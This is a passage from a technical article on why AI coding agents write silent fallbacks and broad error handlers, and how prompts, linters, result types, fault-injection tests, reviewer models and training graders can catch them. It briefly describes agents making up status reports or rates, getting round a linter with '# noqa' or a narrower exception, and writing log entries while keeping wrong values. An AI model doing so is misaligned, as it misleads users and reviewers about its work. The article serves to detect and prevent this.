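OpenAI's rule concerns visibility, while Anthropic's concerns necessity. Anthropic's sentence about defensive code doesn't exclude the second handler by itself, but the same sample also limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary", which would probably exclude the handler.

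Both rules on error handling would allow the agent to use yesterday's rate and label it as such in the report, because an outage can happen and the label makes the substitute visible. Neither rule covers whether the report's readers would accept an old rate.

OpenAI's prompt also contains an instruction that could encourage fallbacks. If details are missing, the agent should make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version, and it should not end with questions unless it is "truly blocked". An agent with no access key for the rate service could treat the key as a missing detail and invent rates. It could also treat the key as a blocker and follow another line of the prompt by ending with an explicit blocker and a specific question.

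### Guidance for newer models

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, but its guides to those models, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, don't include the rule or mention broad catches or silent defaults. The sample coding prompt for GPT-6.2 tells the model to preserve the behavior that callers rely on unless the task requires a change. A cautious agent might take that as a reason to leave a compatibility shim in the code.

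Anthropic still includes its rule in the general guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. But it presents the rule as a remedy for a tendency to overengineer in two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and advises readers to test such model-specific techniques before using them on another model. Its overview of the separate guides for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 lists topics such as approvals, code ownership and progress updates, but not error handling.

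Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the rule and adds another against backwards-compatibility shims "when you can just change the code". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a broader rule about scope. It tells the model to report, not fix, any existing bug it notices that doesn't block the task. If the request is ambiguous, the model should choose the most direct reading and state that assumption in its summary. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model may also add steps that nobody requested.

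Anthropic and OpenAI have also found that shorter prompts work well. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic had found that strict rules were wrong for some requests and conflicted with what users wanted. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* compares captured copies of the prompts and reports that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the instruction "don't add error handling", while the prompt for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was about 70% shorter. Vaughan's *Outcome-First Prompting* reports that leaner prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by 10–15% in OpenAI's internal coding evaluations.

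Newer models may still need a rule about fallbacks despite these results. Silent fallbacks usually pass ordinary tests, so a shorter prompt could have led to more of them without lowering the scores.

Anthropic replaced its detailed rule about code comments with an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it. Applying the same instruction to error handling would help in a project that lets errors propagate, but it could make things worse in a project full of broad catch blocks.

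### Do agents follow the rules?

Anthropic says that with its scope instruction for Fable 5.1, unrequested additions "drop substantially with no measurable change in task success". It gives no figures and doesn't say how many of the additions were fallbacks.

Another Anthropic instruction tells Fable 5 to check every claim about its progress against the result of a tool it has run. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Such checks might not expose a silent default, though, because the program's output can look normal.

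Giving the agent permission to fail may help when it can't do what the user asked. Anthropic's general guide includes a sample instruction for the model to tell the user if a task is infeasible or a test is wrong, instead of working around the problem. Similar permission greatly reduced wrong answers in the experiment with suspect data described earlier.

Outside researchers have mostly studied instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files well, and that the agents ran more tests and used more of the project's own tools, which made the work more expensive. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), summarizing that research, reports that the files raised costs by more than 20% and tended to reduce task success. Other controlled studies have had mixed results, according to *What Open-Source Projects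 Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

Compliance may also decline during a long session. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code and found that the structure of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance, but the agent became less likely to comply as it wrote more functions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes the second result as exploratory. If it also holds for error handling, agents would be least likely to follow a rule during long unsupervised runs, where hidden failures can spread furthest.

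A rule in a file that the agent doesn't read has no effect. In another experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The count excludes AGENTS.md, which is always loaded.

Agents can also follow instructions that they should ignore. Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%. If a file still contains an old line such as "always return a default rate", agents may keep writing fallbacks long after the team has changed its mind. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files for GPT-6 Astra, because it can be more sensitive to them than earlier models.

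*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that developers consider rules about a program's architecture highly important, but that their files contain mostly low-level rules about workflow and formatting. How errors travel through a program is partly an architectural question, so many projects may have no rule about it. For the invoice program, two lines would be enough:

```
If the exchange rate service fails, stop the report and show the error.
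List any other fallback you add in your summary.
```

The first line specifies what the agent can't work out from the code. Somebody has to write a similar line for each outside service that matters, but only once.

### What a linter can find

A linter, like the AIRA scanner, checks code for known problems without running it. It converts the code into a tree, in which each handler is a separate part with a place for the exception type and a list of instructions. A very small one for Python could look like this:

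```python
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
        if node.type is None:
            print(node.lineno, "catches everything")
        if isinstance(node.body[0], ast.Pass):
            print(node.lineno, "does nothing")
```

The first line converts a file's text into a tree and goes through the tree's parts. The second selects the exception handlers. The next two lines report any handler that names no exception type, and the last two report any handler whose body starts with `pass`.

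Ruff, a linter for Python, and ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, have ready-made rules of this kind:

| Rule | What it flags | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff E722 (`bare-except`) | `except:` with no type | `except Exception:` |
| Ruff BLE001 (`blind-except`) | Catching `Exception` | A handler that logs the stack trace and continues |
| Ruff S110 (`try-except-pass`) | A broad handler containing only `pass` | A handler that returns 0 |
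| ESLint `no-empty` | An empty `catch` block | A block containing only a comment |

The comment in the last row is a real possibility, since the HBase handler described earlier contained only the words "Will never happen".

None of these rules flags the following handler:

```python
except ConnectionError:
    return 1.0
```

The handler that returns a made-up rate catches one specific type of exception and returns a value, just as the shop's good fallback to a saved picture does. To tell them apart, the linter would need the information that customers accept yesterday's saved picture but accountants don't accept a made-up rate. The same linter rules also miss `prices.get(item, 0)` because it has no exception handler.

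An agent that has to satisfy BLE001 can change `Exception` to `ConnectionError` and keep the fallback value of 1.0. This still helps because the handler no longer hides a misspelled function name. The agent can also add a `# noqa` comment, which switches off the rule for that line, but a reviewer can search for those comments.

Linters also help by finding mistakes before a broad catch can hide them. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness (the software that runs an agent's tools) that checks each Python file with Ruff or pyflakes, a similar tool, as soon as the agent edits it. The model immediately sees any problems found, including undefined names and unused imports. The researchers kept this check on in all their experiments, so they didn't measure how much it helped.

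This harness has its own fallback, a syntax-only check. That check would miss a misspelled name, which is still valid syntax. Unless the harness reports which check it ran, an empty list of findings could mean either that the names are correct or that it didn't check them.

In Claude Code, a team can enforce a linter's rules with a Stop hook, a script that can run the linter when the agent tries to finish and make it continue until the code passes. Anthropic notes that Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent eight times in a row, so the team should run the linter again before merging the code. Vaughan advises removing style rules from AGENTS.md when a linter already enforces them, which leaves more room for rules that a linter can't check.

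### Making failure part of the result

A programming language can make a failure harder to ignore. Some languages, such as Rust, have a result type, which holds either the value that a function was meant to produce or a description of what went wrong. A Python version could look like this:

```python
@dataclass
class Rate:
    value: float

@dataclass
class Failed:
    reason: str

def rate_to_euros(currency) -> Rate | Failed:
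    ...
```

`Rate` holds a number and `Failed` holds an explanation. The `def` line declares that the function returns one or the other, and the dots stand for the function's body.

Suppose the agent now writes `rate_to_euros("USD").value` without considering a failure. A type checker, which checks before the program runs that the code uses each kind of value correctly, will report that `Failed` has no `value`. This version passes:

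```python
result = rate_to_euros(invoice.currency)
if isinstance(result, Failed):
    raise RuntimeError(result.reason)
total = total + invoice.amount * result.value
```

If the request failed, the second and third lines stop the program and give the reason. The type checker accepts the last line because `result` can only be a `Rate` by then.

A result type also keeps one failure separate from others. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system in which a program calls an AI agent to write code, and a compiler checks the code before it runs. If the agent can't produce acceptable code, the call raises an exception. The generated code can itself call the agent, so a `try` around the outer call also catches failures from the inner calls, even unrelated ones. The system therefore offers a second kind of call that returns either the result or the compiler's messages, so the calling code can respond to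 that call's failure alone.

But an agent can still discard the failure in one line:

```python
rate = result.value if isinstance(result, Rate) else 1.0
```

The type checker accepts this line, and none of the linter rules in the table flags it. The Rust equivalent, `unwrap_or(1.0)`, is even shorter. A result type makes the caller choose a response, but the caller can choose badly. Java's rule about handling exceptions, described earlier, has the same weakness.

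An agent can also avoid the choice with a cast, which makes the type checker treat a value as a different type. In its Codex prompt, OpenAI tells the agent to avoid unnecessary casts. There seems to be no study of whether agents write fewer silent defaults in languages with result types.

### Breaking a dependency on purpose

A fault injection test can catch a silent default whatever form the code takes, because the test checks what the program does. The test in the previous section broke one function. This one runs the whole nightly report while the rate service is unreachable:

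```python
def test_rate_service_down():
    settings = {**os.environ, "RATES_URL": "http://localhost:1"}
    run = subprocess.run(["python", "report.py"], env=settings,
                         capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert run.returncode != 0
    assert "refused" in run.stderr
```

The program reads the rate service's address from a setting called `RATES_URL`. The second line changes it to an address on the test computer where nothing answers. The next two lines run the report and record what it prints.

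When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number, which is 0 if the program succeeded. The first `assert` requires a number other than 0. The second requires the error output to include "refused", which Python prints when another computer refuses a connection.

If any function in the program replaces the missing rate with 1.0, the report finishes normally and the test fails. The test also fails if the program stops with only the message "Something went wrong", because whoever has to fix it wouldn't know where to start.

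This test covers only one kind of failure. The service could also be slow, reject an expired subscription or send a reply without the rate. Incomplete replies are worth testing separately, because agents in the earlier experiments were more likely to make up results after incomplete data than after a refusal. With five outside services and four kinds of failure each, a team would need 20 tests, so it may write them only for results that people rely on.

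The user may have to ask for these tests. The sample prompt for GPT-6.2 tells the model to skip new tests unless the user or the project requires them, or a specific regression would otherwise go unnoticed. The sample for Fable 5.1 limits permanent tests to tasks that call for them and projects that already have similar ones. Both instructions reduce clutter, but they also make an agent less likely to write such a test unprompted.

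Mutation testing can find error handlers that no test checks. If a tool changes a handler's `return 1.0` to `return 2.0` and every test still passes, somebody should review the handler. But if the agent has written a test that requires exactly 1.0, that test fails after the change, and the tool counts the fallback as tested.

Checks also need to be tested. In Wu's personal assistant, an automatic audit was supposed to confirm that certain rules always held. For 67 of its checks, the audit looked for the code under the wrong label, found nothing and ran an empty string. Python runs an empty string without an error, so all 67 checks passed for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking what a new check was meant to protect and seeing the check still pass.

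An earlier version of the audit counted only checks that reported a violation. If a check crashed, the audit left it out and still reported that all the rules held.

### Reviewers that look for silent failures

A team can have another AI model look only for hidden failures. Glama's *silent-failure-hunter* is a prompt for such a reviewer. It runs on GPT-5.2-Codex but refers to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, so it seems to be adapted from a version for Claude.

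Under the prompt, the model must first find every place in a pull request where the program responds to a failure. These places include handlers, default values and JavaScript's `?.` operator, which skips a step if a value is missing. The model must then list the unexpected errors each handler could hide and check whether the user requested the fallback or the project's specification describes it. Linters can't do this last check, and neither company's rule on error handling includes it.

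The model must rate silent failures and broad catches as critical, unjustified fallbacks as high severity, and missing context as medium. It must also explain how each problem affects users and suggest corrected code.

The prompt is strict enough to produce false alarms. It defines any error without proper logging and a message to the user as a critical defect. The shop's product page, which only counts how often the recommendations panel is missing, would probably fail on both points, although customers lose nothing by not knowing. The prompt also requires the model to report every problem, "no matter how minor". If a pull request has 20 handlers and three are bad, a reviewer that flags all 20 finds every bad one, but 17 of its reports are wrong.

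Glama gives no accuracy figures. To measure accuracy, researchers would need pull requests in which programmers had already labeled the good and bad handlers. They would count how many bad ones the reviewer found and how many of its reports were correct.

*OmniCode*, by Sonwane and colleagues, uses a more balanced criterion. Code should handle expected failures at the right layer, with a fallback where appropriate, and should not swallow unexpected ones. A reviewer using this criterion could approve the missing panel and still reject the rate of 1.0.

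A reviewer that hasn't seen the work in progress may also help. Anthropic says that for Fable 5, separate agents with a fresh context tend to do better than a model that criticizes its own work. For Opus 5, it recommends removing instructions to verify with other agents, because the model already checks its own work and the instructions may make it check too much. Anthropic doesn't give results for error handling with either recommendation. A fresh reviewer may share the writer's habits if both use the same model.

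### Training against hidden failures

A change in training could affect every project that uses the model, while instructions and reviews affect one project at a time. The penalty in the earlier reward calculation works only if the grader can detect silent fallbacks. The training tasks therefore have to include real failures, and the grader has to be able to identify the right response to each one.

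Penalizing every handler wouldn't be enough, as these three possible tasks show. The table gives the scores for two simple habits:

| Task and failure | Never handles errors | Always substitutes a default |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice report: the rate service is down | 1 (stops with an error) | 0 (wrong total) |
| Order form: a customer types "two" | 0 (crashes) | 0 (orders one item) |
| Product page: the user asked for a saved picture if the image server is down | 0 (no page) | 1 (shows the saved picture) |

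A model with either habit scores 1 out of 3. To score 3, it must stop in the first task, ask the customer again in the second and use the saved picture in the third.

The grader would also have to check whether the agent's summary disclosed any substitute. The grader couldn't rely on one sign of honesty, such as a log entry, because the model might learn to write the log entry and still continue with the wrong value.

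Neither company describes such a reward in its prompting guides. The closest is OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to adhere closely to AGENTS.md files, which should make a project's own rule about fallbacks more effective but doesn't help a user who hasn't written one.

### When a rule removes too much

Coding models also leave out error handling that a program needs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzed 86,726 errors in code that seven models wrote in four programming languages. Some of the code didn't compile, and some crashed while it ran. Weak input handling and missing boundary checks were recurring causes.

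The study did not cover programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so it could find missing handlers but not harmful fallbacks, and it can't show which problem is more common. The same model could make both mistakes, for example by putting a broad catch around a calculation that never fails and not checking customer input.

A rule such as "don't add error handling" could make the second problem worse, especially without Anthropic's exception for system boundaries. Even with the exception, the agent has to recognize a boundary. Suppose it is writing this function for the shop:

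```python
def line_total(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity
```

A second check here is unnecessary if another function has already checked the quantity. But if the quantity comes straight from the order form, a customer can enter -3. An order for -3 kettles at 30 euros each then totals -90 euros, and Python raises no exception because the multiplication is valid.

Leaving out an error handler usually exposes a problem. If the agent wrongly assumes that `fetch_rate` can't fail and writes no handler, the report stops and somebody sees why. Leaving out a check can hide the problem instead. If the agent wrongly assumes that a quantity can't be negative, the shop may accept an order for -3 kettles and pay the customer.

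A team that wants fewer fallbacks can therefore forbid handlers that hide errors without discouraging checks that raise them. OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex makes roughly this distinction by forbidding broad catches and silent defaults but not validation. To check whether a rule also removes useful checks, the team can give the agent the same tasks with and without the rule, then test the resulting programs with inputs such as "two" and -3 and with a broken service.
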